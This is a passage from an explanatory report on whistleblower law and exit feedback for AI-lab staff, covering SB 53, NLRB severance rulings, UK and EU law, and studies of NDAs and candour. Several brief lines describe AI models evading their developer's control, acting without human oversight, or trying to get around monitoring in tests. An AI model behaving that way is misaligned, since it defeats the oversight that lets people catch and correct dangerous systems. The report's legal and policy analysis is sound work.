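Petra may also worry that her report would contain trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer is supposed to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements, or it cannot claim extra damages and legal fees under the Act from that employee. If Petra suspects a violation, she could show her own lawyer the facts before deciding whether to go to anyone else. The immunity covers only trade-secret law, so an employer could still sue for breach of the NDA, although a court might well refuse to enforce it against a confidential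 report of wrongdoing.

### The labour board and severance agreements

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) enforces the right of private-sector staff to act together over their working conditions. Its 2023 decision in *McLaren Macomb* concerned an employer that had offered furloughed staff severance agreements banning them from disparaging it or revealing the terms. The NLRB's *Board Rules that Employers May Not Offer Severance Agreements* explains that the employer broke the law by offering terms that required staff to give up their rights so broadly, whether or not anyone signed. OpenAI's old exit papers contained both kinds of ban.

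The decision has never protected everyone who leaves an AI developer. Jenner & Block's *NLRB Limits Employers’ Use of Non-Disparagement and Confidentiality Provisions* notes that these rights belong to non-supervisory employees, so a researcher who manages a team may have none. The employee's statement must also concern working conditions. Petra's complaint could qualify if she said that managers gave her team too little time to finish its tests, but it would be harder to bring a warning that the model is dangerous to the public within the protection.

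*McLaren Macomb* was still binding in late November 2026, but its prospects were poor. The Board applied it in April in *Prime Communications*, and Franczek's *NLRB Maintains McLaren Severance Agreement Standard for Now* explains that the members declined to reconsider it because they lacked the three votes the Board traditionally requires to overturn a precedent. A third Republican member joined in August. Later that month the NLRB's general counsel, Crystal Carey, published a memorandum listing precedents she wanted the Board to overturn. According to Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent*, she is challenging *McLaren Macomb* through *Valley Radiology*. An NLRB judge had already ordered the employer in that case to rescind or revise its non-disparagement and confidentiality terms. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that the employer accepted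 that *McLaren Macomb* governed its agreement and said it would ask the Board to reverse the decision.

The new majority has already begun to overturn other precedents. National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026) describes a ruling of 23 September that restored a more employer-friendly test for misconduct during union activity. Even a precedent that survives depends on the general counsel for enforcement. An employee can file a charge, but only the general counsel can prosecute it, and The Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026) notes that nobody can review her decision not to. *McLaren Macomb* may therefore not protect a leaver who plans to speak in two years' time.

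### California's SB 53

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first US state law written to protect AI whistleblowers, and it covers some reports about risks that break no law. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, found that xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers and that only OpenAI was large. The list has probably grown since, because companies' models and revenues have grown.

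Only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting risks that break no law. The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines this as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if it leads to injury or loss, and a loss of control that injures someone. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone responsible for information security, or only catastrophic risk specialists, and that courts may have to decide. Petra tested models before the company used them, so she has a good claim to be covered. An engineer on another team who happened to see the same records might not have one.

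The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to attack models in search of weaknesses. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises these late changes for narrowing who is eligible for protection. Its title goes too far, since the law does give new protection to the people most likely to understand a catastrophic risk.

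Neither the definition nor the main section mentions former staff. A departing employee can argue that the law applies to her exit agreement, because she is usually still employed when the company offers it, and a developer may not "make" or "enforce" a contract that blocks protected reports. Her position is weaker if she waits a year to contact an official, because a court could find that she is no longer an "employee" of any kind. Someone in Petra's position who is ready to report would therefore be safer doing so before her last day.

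**Which risks qualify.** A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk as a foreseeable and material one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

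- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers a developer's use of its own model, including internal deployment. But LawAI notes that it oddly excludes a danger to 49 people and a cyberattack of any size that a person directs the model to carry out. New York's general whistleblower law, by comparison, covers significant harm to a single person.

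Under the main section, as published on FindLaw, a contract may not stop a covered employee from taking such information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or nonprofits, and in LawAI's view it may not include members of Congress either, because the law does not define "federal authority".

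Petra may have a better argument. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If the unfinished tests were part of her employer's published framework, the company broke the law by skipping them. California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, then protects any employee who reports the breach to a government agency, and she would not have to estimate how many people might die. The wording of a company's published framework therefore matters to leavers, because they can lawfully report the company for breaking any firm commitment in it.

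An employer can also claim that it punished someone for another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such cases easier to bring. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also make the company pay her legal fees. But the state can fine the company at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a company with revenue of half a billion dollars.

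A separate California statute protects disclosures to anyone, including the press. Since 2022, section 12964.5 of the Government Code has made it unlawful for a separation agreement to stop someone from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. Lawmakers wrote it mainly for harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct that the employee reasonably believes is unlawful. It does not protect the disclosure of a danger that breaks no law, and it is uncertain whether a skipped safety test would count as an act "in the workplace".

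### Bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill expressly covers former employees and independent contractors, and would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, of breaches of federal law, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety, which could include lawful conduct.

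Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, doubts that such wording would cover every serious AI risk. He told Transformer that less familiar dangers, such as those from AI persuasion, may not clearly count as public health matters.

A second proposal could remove some protection. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it combines whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws on how companies develop models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that states could still pass laws of general application and regulate models after deployment. On that description, section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry.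 But if Congress displaced SB 53's rules on safety frameworks, a developer that ignored its own framework would no longer be breaking state law, so its staff could no longer report this as a violation.

### Britain

British law is older than SB 53 and covers more ordinary dangers. Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 may already have voided part of Google DeepMind's lifelong clause, but it helps a worker only if her disclosure is protected. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures. IBTimes UK explains that these include crimes, breaches of legal duty and dangers to health and safety. A danger therefore qualifies even if it is lawful or threatens only one person.

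However, a future danger must be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal read in *Kraus v Penson* (2003) as "more probable than not". That test is hard to meet for someone worried about a small chance of a very large disaster. A researcher who thinks an untested model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm has a good reason to speak, but may not be protected under that reading.

Protection continues after a worker leaves. The Act defines workers to include people whose employment has ended, and in *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006) the Court of Appeal held that a former employee can claim for retaliation that happens after the job ends.

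How much a worker must prove depends on whom she tells. The conditions are lightest when she tells her employer or her lawyer. Telling an outside body counts as telling the employer if she does so under a procedure the employer has authorised, so a British company has a simple way to protect people who answer an independent exit survey. If she tells a regulator, it must be one the government has designated for the subject, and she must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, so she may have to present her concern as a matter of, say, health and safety or data protection.

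Telling anyone else, including a nonprofit or a newspaper, is a "wider disclosure" with stricter conditions. She must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must act reasonably in all the circumstances. One of the following must also apply:

- she has already told her employer or the designated regulator substantially the same thing;
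- she reasonably believes that her employer will retaliate if she tells either of them;
- there is no designated regulator, and she reasonably believes that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence.

If the failure is exceptionally serious, she does not have to meet this last set of conditions, but a tribunal will still consider whom she told and whether telling them was reasonable.

### The European Union

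The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 sets minimum rules that each member state puts into its own law. Article 24 forbids any agreement to waive or limit the Directive's rights, including an agreement to take future disputes to arbitration. The Directive expressly protects people who report after their job has ended. Transformer treats its protections as still partly valid in Britain, but people leaving jobs there need to rely on the 1996 Act.

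The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. A "breach" includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it is not illegal. A person who reports in the reasonable but mistaken belief that a breach occurred is still protected. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the Directive to breaches of that Act from August 2026. The AI Office, which supervises the most capable models for the European Commission, opened a secure online tool for such reports in November 2025. Until August 2026, people who used the tool could report confidentially, but the Directive protected them only if their report also concerned another field on its list.

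A former employee can report to an authority without telling the company first. Before going public, she must usually have reported to an authority and waited three months, or six in some cases, without seeing appropriate action. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach poses an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that an authority would be unlikely to deal with it. The Directive's preamble treats information given to civil society groups the same way as information given to the press.

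### Petra's concern in three cities

Suppose that Petra's employer did nothing unlawful. An unpublished internal policy required the tests her team had not finished, and the company made no claims about those tests to investors. Petra has now left. She believes the testing was inadequate and would like to tell a regulator, a safety nonprofit or a newspaper. The table shows how far the law would protect her against the terms she signed if she had worked in San Francisco, London or Berlin.

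| Whom she tells | San Francisco | London | Berlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Perhaps, if she can point to a specific catastrophic danger and a court accepts that a leaver is a "covered employee" | Yes, if she reasonably believes that someone's safety is likely to be at risk and chooses the right regulator | No, unless she reasonably believes that the company broke the law |
| A safety nonprofit | No | Perhaps, under the conditions for wider disclosure | No, for the same reason as with a regulator |
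| A newspaper | No | Perhaps, but it is harder to show that the choice was reasonable | No, for the same reason as with a regulator |

In San Francisco, she would struggle to show a "specific and substantial danger", because an unfinished test by itself shows only what the company did not know. If the completed half of the tests had found that the model tried to get around its monitoring, she would have something specific to give the Attorney General. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act where nobody has broken the law, so even a protected report might achieve little. If she then gave the same facts to a nonprofit, SB 53 would not protect her, and the company could sue her for breaching the NDA.

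In London, if she uses her exit interview to tell the company about the unfinished tests and it does nothing, she has met one of the conditions for later going to a nonprofit or a newspaper, provided that she tells them substantially the same thing. She should keep a dated note of what she said. A tribunal would probably find it easier to accept a private briefing to a research group with the expertise to assess the problem than an interview with a tabloid. If she sold her story, she would risk losing her legal protection. She would still have to show that harm was likely, which might be her weakest point because nothing went wrong when the company used the model.

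Berlin is the worst of the three for this concern, even though EU law has the clearest ban on waiving rights. Those rights cover breaches, and there was none on these facts. Her best argument would be that she reasonably thought the AI Act required the tests. That argument has some basis, since the Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. But most of its duties concern models placed on the EU market, and it is unclear how far they apply to a model used only inside the company.

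She would have stronger protection in some other EU countries, because member states may go beyond the Directive. Irish law covers dangers to health and safety much as British law does, and French law covers threats to the general interest. An international company that used a single exit agreement would therefore give the same terms to staff with quite different rights.

In all three cities the law protects a particular disclosure, not everything else the person says. If Petra's report to a regulator also contained details of an unrelated product, or if she repeated the report on a podcast, she would have to justify that disclosure separately. The right to report also does not give her a general right to copy files when she leaves.

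### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

An invalid clause looks the same as a valid one. Section 43J and SB 53 do not require anyone to remove invalid wording from existing contracts, and they leave a clause in force for any statement they do not protect. Many employers add a sentence such as "nothing in this agreement limits rights that cannot lawfully be waived". That may keep the contract enforceable in court, but the former employee still has to work out which rights those are.

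In American courts, each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Suppose Petra, a former employee, is considering giving a warning about the company. She thinks there is one chance in 50 that it will sue her, and that defending herself would cost $300,000. Her expected cost is $6,000, with a small risk of a bill she cannot pay, and the benefit of her warning goes only to other people. She could reasonably stay quiet even if she were sure of winning. The fee rule in SB 53 helps only people who sue successfully under that law.

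Threatening to sue costs a company much less than suing. An AI company sent the AI Whistleblowing Initiative a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. The Initiative's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that he was comfortable with the group's legal position but that the letter had still taken up valuable time and energy. An individual former employee would probably find such a letter harder to ignore.

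Almost every protection depends on a judgement that someone else will make later, such as whether a belief was reasonable or a danger was specific. The rules also change. The NLRB allowed broad non-disparagement terms in severance agreements in 2020, ruled against them in 2023 and may well allow them again. A lifelong clause can remain in force through several changes in the law, so a lawyer's advice to a departing employee today may not hold in ten years.

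Many American contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, who can issue a temporary order long before anyone decides whether the clause is valid. Meta obtained such an order against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a critical book about the company, *Careless People*, in 2025. The order barred her from promoting the book even though the dispute was unresolved. Months later, at a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook, according to Transformer.

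Arbitration is often confidential too, so a former employee who defeats a clause may be unable to tell others. In August 2026 the NLRB considered a supermarket chain's compulsory arbitration policy, which included confidentiality terms. National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* reports that the majority held that the policy did not unlawfully interfere with access to the Board, because it clearly stated that employees could still file charges there. The dispute began with a lawsuit that a security guard brought in 2009, and few people leaving a job would want to spend 17 years testing their contract.

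Employers can easily remove much of this deterrent by writing the carve-out in plain words. A sentence that lets a departing employee report safety concerns to any government body, whether or not they involve a breach of the law, would spare her from deciding whether her concern meets SB 53's definition. If the company also wants her to speak to a particular nonprofit or reviewer, it has to name that body and also lift the confidentiality terms, because the law in San Francisco and Berlin would not protect Petra's conversation with it.

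## How far contracts and other pressures reduce candour

If a company withdraws its non-disparagement clauses and still hears few complaints, it needs to know whether the clauses were the main obstacle to candour or a minor one. The evidence from AI developers is mostly testimony. Among American workers more generally, economists have measured a modest rise in criticism when the law weakens restrictive terms.

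### Measured effects outside AI

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied laws that California, New Jersey and Illinois passed during the #MeToo movement. The laws stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, although New Jersey's covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. California's took effect in January 2019 and applied to agreements people had already signed, while the other two applied only to new ones.

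The economists used about 3.7 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where current and former staff anonymously rate their employers from one to five stars. They also used a survey of 33,000 workers to find the share under a confidentiality agreement in each of 15 industries. That share ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

The study used a method called triple differences, because comparing ratings in California before and after the law would also have captured the effects of other rules the same states were passing to improve workplaces. It measured how ratings changed after the laws, whether they changed more in industries where the agreements were common, and whether that gap grew more in the three states than elsewhere. A new rule on harassment training that affected every industry in California equally would cancel out.

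In an industry with average coverage, the laws lowered ratings by about 0.16 stars, or 5%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. *PNAS* published a revised version of the study in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) contains similar or slightly larger figures.

| Change after the laws | 2022 working paper | 2026 published version |
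|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Down 5% | Down 6% |
| Length of the "cons" section | Up 8% | Up 8% |
| Reviews that mention harassment | Up 22% | Up 24% |
| Advice to management | Up 3% | Up 6% |

The rise in advice to management is the most relevant finding for exit feedback, because it suggests that some people had been holding back comments their employer could have used. People who left poor ratings also became 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which makes their complaints easier to interpret.

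Charges of sexual harassment filed with the EEOC rose by 26% in the three states relative to the others. Workers had always had a legal right to file those charges, whatever they had signed, so if the laws caused the increase, the old agreements had been deterring people from using that right. But this comparison is weaker than the one for reviews, because the EEOC's figures do not identify the industry and charges from women had already risen the year before.

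The estimates for reviews are also uncertain. The 5% figure compares the average industry with a hypothetical one that has no confidentiality agreements, and no industry in the survey came close to that. The differences between real industries are smaller. The estimate implies that ratings fell by about 0.08 stars more in professional services than in construction. New Jersey's law had no statistically detectable effect on its own. When Sockin and colleagues assigned the laws to random states 500 times, 5% of the trials produced a larger drop, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. They also could not observe when any misconduct took place. They think it more likely that people became more willing to report misconduct than that misconduct increased, since firms that cannot hide it have more reason to prevent it.

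Besides narrowing contracts, the laws protected people against retaliation, and news coverage at the time drew attention to the subject. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20–30% of the effect to that coverage. They could not separate the effects of confidentiality agreements from those of non-disparagement clauses, because employers often combine them. A company that deletes a clause without protecting or informing anyone will probably see a smaller change than these laws produced.

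The press shows a similar pattern. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that firms received more coverage, and more negative coverage, after states weakened non-disclosure agreements about misconduct. Most of the increase concerned firms with large workforces and high media visibility. But reviews and articles capture only what people say in public. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a 2026 draft, notes that employees probably still share information by word of mouth. An employer can therefore have a bad reputation among researchers that the press hasn't reported.

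These studies give no figure for AI developers. The laws concerned unlawful conduct, and Petra's complaint may not involve any. A Glassdoor reviewer at a large firm is harder to identify than a member of a small testing team. Petra has more money at stake than most workers, but she can more easily afford a lawyer. The effect is probably in the same direction for her, but it may differ in size.

### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

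Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Meta, left in 2017 under a separation agreement that barred her from disparaging the company. Meta enforced the agreement over her book, *Careless People*, which came out on 11 March 2025. The next day, an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and to stop making critical remarks about Meta. The arbitrator thought Meta would probably prove that she had breached the agreement, but did not decide whether the book was true. Meta said the book contained old claims and false accusations.

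Macmillan, the book's publisher, had signed nothing with Meta and kept selling it despite the order. The dispute probably helped make it a bestseller. Wynn-Williams also testified to a US Senate subcommittee that April. But in September 2025 Louise Haigh, a British MP, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta replied that the sum came from an agreement she had signed voluntarily, and that she had not had to pay anything.

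The case is more discouraging for an ordinary leaver than the book's sales suggest. At $50,000 a breach, five interviews would cost Petra $250,000, and she has no publisher to keep promoting her account if she has to stop.

### What AI staff say they fear

AI staff who explain their caution cite other worries besides lawsuits. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter objected to restrictive agreements but raised retaliation as a separate problem. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its statement that some signatories "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", given the industry's history.

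AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, has since gathered more cases, covering six people who publicly raised concerns about technology companies and 16 instances between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. One of these accounts may itself deter people from speaking anonymously, because OpenAI's security team reportedly built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out which employees had had access to leaked information that appeared in news stories.

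One insider told AIWI in 2025 that they expected subtle, indirect consequences, rather than dismissal, for using the official channels. Another said they felt uncomfortable even asking how the company's whistleblowing procedure worked. A waiver would do little for either of them, because neither concern was about a contract.

Such accounts cannot show how common the fear is. AIWI chose its 22 cases from more than 70, all involving people who did speak, and did not ask the companies for their side. It has also been surveying staff at six developers anonymously, but had not published the results as of June 2026.

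The lifelong clause in British contracts may make Google DeepMind staff cautious, but staff have also described a fear of reprisals at work. Axios's sources for *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) withheld their names because they feared retaliation. In an older column, Parmy Olson reported that Matt Whaley, a union officer who had advised DeepMind staff on bullying and harassment, found them unusually afraid of repercussions for speaking to management. People who seek a union's help with bullying are likely to be more fearful than their colleagues, so his impression may not hold for the whole company. According to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, a DeepMind researcher has also brought an unfair dismissal claim, alleging that Google fired them for protesting against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes the claim.

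Staff may also withhold their names for tactical reasons. For *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) spoke to two anonymous people campaigning for a union at DeepMind's London office. A Serbian student movement that deliberately had no public leaders partly inspired their campaign.

Sources also told Axios that Google's contract with the Pentagon often came up in exit interviews. Some leavers apparently tell their employer in private what their colleagues will not tell a reporter under their own names. However, the contract was already public and many staff opposed it, so mentioning it took less courage than reporting a skipped safety test would.

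### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

Fear of losing one's job became a public issue in October 2026, when Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang revealed how OpenAI had fired them. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. Korbak had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believes it fired him for this.

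Wang gave a different explanation for her own dismissal, writing that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ, she said she had once needed the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their concern that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. They said they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and denied being the source of a press leak. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports that they also said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from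 material before sharing it.

OpenAI replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Besides the violations of its information rules, its research leaders alleged a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. They also agreed with the letter on preserving the ability to monitor models and said contracts with outside safety assessors were nearly ready. They gave no details of the violations, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

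The letter acknowledges that Wang accidentally clicked on a sensitive email, so OpenAI did not invent that episode, but its seriousness is disputed. OpenAI has not publicly explained what was wrong with Korbak's messages to METR, and METR declined to comment. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what information they were supposed to have leaked. This history is equally consistent with OpenAI enforcing its secrecy rules strictly and with OpenAI using them against awkward employees.

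The evidence for a chilling effect from the dismissals comes from three people with a grievance against OpenAI, who were describing the state of mind of colleagues they no longer worked with. They may well be right, and Wang wrote that they were still hearing about rumours spreading inside the company. A fair test would compare how often staff raised safety concerns or consulted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals.

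OpenAI's denial does not refute the claim either. A researcher who fully believes it still knows that the company dismissed the person responsible for talking to METR. She does not know which of his messages broke the rules, so the safest course is to send fewer messages.

There is no sign that a non-disparagement clause played any part. OpenAI had removed such clauses from its standard departure papers two years earlier, and all three researchers publicly criticised the company within a week or two. By then they had lost their jobs, while the colleagues they were worried about still had theirs.

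### Pressures that outlast the contract

If Petra's employer sent her a full written waiver of her non-disparagement clause, she could criticise the company without breaching it, but much of what had held her back would remain.

Her shares would still give her a reason to stay quiet, even if the company could no longer stop her from selling them. If she owns $2 million of stock and her account of the unfinished tests lowers its price by 5%, she loses $100,000. A stock market listing would let her sell without waiting for a tender offer, but until she sold, she would still lose money if the price fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list.

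Petra also needs another job. A former manager could harm her chances with a lukewarm reference, and she might never find out. Few organisations do her kind of work, and the nonprofits that might value her frankness often depend on developers for access to models. AIWI reports that Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000 in compensation but is still unemployed. Someone in Petra's position may conclude from his case that employers avoid people who report problems, although one case cannot prove it.

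Friendship can keep people quiet even when no one threatens them. Petra's own team had not finished the tests, and the decision to use the model early may not have been theirs. If she describes what happened, readers may blame her friends, who still have to work there. So she might tell the company that "testing needs more time" and leave out the episode that convinced her.

Loyalty to a company's mission may also lead people to hold back. Jacob Coxon wrote on leaving Anthropic that its staff work on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. Someone who accepts that theory may keep quiet about a real fault because publicity would help a competitor she considers worse. An interviewer who asks only whether she fears retaliation will not learn about the fault, because she can truthfully answer no.

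Security duties, such as keeping quiet about unrepaired weaknesses in a model's safeguards, should survive any waiver. But a conscientious person can apply them too broadly. For example, they might withhold the fact that tests were unfinished, as well as details of the weaknesses the tests were meant to find.

### The people who did speak

Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, announced his resignation in May 2024 and gave his reasons on X three days later. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes his statement that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His most specific complaint was that his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. He did not say how much it received or which research had suffered. More broadly, he wanted the company to spend more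 effort on security, monitoring and the effects on society, according to Digi24's *OpenAI dizolvă echipa concentrată pe riscurile pe termen lung ale AI*. He posted this several days before OpenAI began withdrawing its lifelong ban on disparagement. Neither article reports whether he had signed it, but leavers then had 60 days to decide, so he could have posted before doing so.

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a two-page letter with footnotes. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* quotes his warnings of a world "in peril" and of pressure to set aside what matters most, but does not mention any particular decision or incident, or what he had signed. Anthropic had promised in 2024 that its non-disparagement clauses would not stop anyone from raising safety concerns, so such a clause would not easily explain the vagueness. He may have been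 protecting confidential information, or he may have wanted to write about something larger than his employer.

Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced her resignation in *The New York Times* and objected to one product decision, putting advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the advertisements and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers, but Hitzig argued that the income would give it strong reasons to break those rules. She could be specific because the plan was public and the prediction was her own, though she was not reporting something OpenAI had done. Tech Brew does not say what she signed, but OpenAI's standard papers no longer contained a non-disparagement clause when she left.

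Coxon criticised two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, when he resigned in September 2026. He wrote that neither was acting responsibly, that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff were caught in a race. Nolan describes no breach of a particular safety rule in his post and does not mention his contract terms.

Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system safe. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. Anthropic's staff can evidently say alarming things about the whole industry under their own names, but this does not show that they could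 as easily report that a particular team had skipped a test.

A researcher who had quit Google DeepMind was more specific, writing in Transformer that Google's classified Pentagon deal had made no binding concessions to employees with ethical objections. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Each of them took a smaller risk than someone who resigns alone, and they did not accuse any one employer of misconduct.

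Most of these named critics discussed priorities, motives or products that the public already knew about. The anonymous accounts that AIWI collected contain more operational detail. In April 2025, for example, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. This pattern would fit if confidentiality agreements now restrict named leavers more than non-disparagement clauses do. It could also arise because journalists look for details, while people explaining a resignation prefer to write about principles.

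### What silence can show

The number of leavers who criticise a lab publicly shows little about candour without the number who had something to criticise. If ten leavers speak out in a year, they could be ten of the 12 who had serious concerns or ten of 200. A rise to 20 the following year could mean that more people had concerns, that more felt free to state them, or that more left.

In May 2024 Transformer listed eight safety-minded people who had recently left OpenAI, but it could quote only two of them, Leike and Kokotajlo, as saying they had left over safety. William Saunders, who was also on the list, signed the "Right to Warn" letter within weeks, so his earlier silence had not meant he was content.

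Not everyone who leaves quietly is hiding something. People leave for money, family or a more interesting problem. In the week that Sharma and Hitzig resigned, two of xAI's founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left with friendly posts, which may have been sincere or merely polite.

People sometimes stay silent because they have no safe way to answer. Before Sam Altman returned to OpenAI's board in March 2024, investigators examined the events around his brief removal. According to Transformer, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had no way to share information with the investigators confidentially. Any silence from staff is therefore poor evidence of what they thought.

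Anyone who reads exit feedback should record a skipped question as missing, not as a report of no concerns. If 30 people leave a company and none reports a safety concern, that may be a good sign if all 30 answered the question. But if 22 skipped it, the company knows the views of only eight, and statistical correction can only estimate the rest. The company would learn more by comparing what leavers said before and after it waived its non-disparagement clauses, or what the same people told human resources and an outside interviewer.

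## How and when to ask: interviews, surveys and later follow-up

Employers tend to ask for exit feedback at a bad moment. For *Don’t Just Say Goodbye; It Doesn't Have to End This Way*, Johns and Singer surveyed an informal sample of 57 human resources practitioners in Australia, which they gathered by asking ten practitioners to pass the survey on to people they knew. Of those surveyed, 87.5% said that their organisation held exit interviews on the last day of work, when leavers are handing back equipment and saying goodbye, and many still need a reference. Two-thirds thought that leavers answered with extreme honesty, but research going back to the 1960s gives good reason to doubt this.

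### How honest leavers are in exit interviews

The usual way to test an exit interview is to ask people again later. In 1969, Lefkowitz and Katz compared the reasons people gave for leaving in exit interviews with those they gave in follow-up questionnaires. The two sets of reasons matched only weakly, according to a review by König, Richter and Isak in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*. Leavers had held back information and given more socially acceptable reasons.

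Hinrichs compared three sources on why professional staff resigned: exit interviews by the company's managers, a questionnaire that its personnel department posted to people afterwards, and interviews by an outside consultant. Giacalone, DiBattista and Duhon (1988) report in *Assessing Intended Employee Behavior in Exit Interviews* that, over three successive years, the pattern of reasons from the managers' interviews did not correlate significantly with the pattern from the questionnaire. Johns and Singer describe research by Woods and colleagues in which people often gave considerably different answers a month after resigning. They tended to cite pay and career prospects when they left, but were more likely to mention a clash of personalities or a supervisor they did not respect when asked later.

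*Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview* (Giacalone, 1988) lists several motives that could explain the difference, drawing on a 1985 study by Zarandona and Camuso and on other work. Leavers have nothing to gain from honesty and may fear retribution. They may want to part on good terms or protect colleagues, or may assume that their supervisors do not care. Most of these motives would apply to Petra, and none depends on a non-disparagement clause.

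Giacalone also ran an experiment in which 99 workers imagined that they had resigned and that the personnel manager wanted their honest views. He gave each worker one of four descriptions at random, telling them to imagine liking or disliking the company and trusting or distrusting the manager. The workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how fully they would express their feelings on 12 topics.

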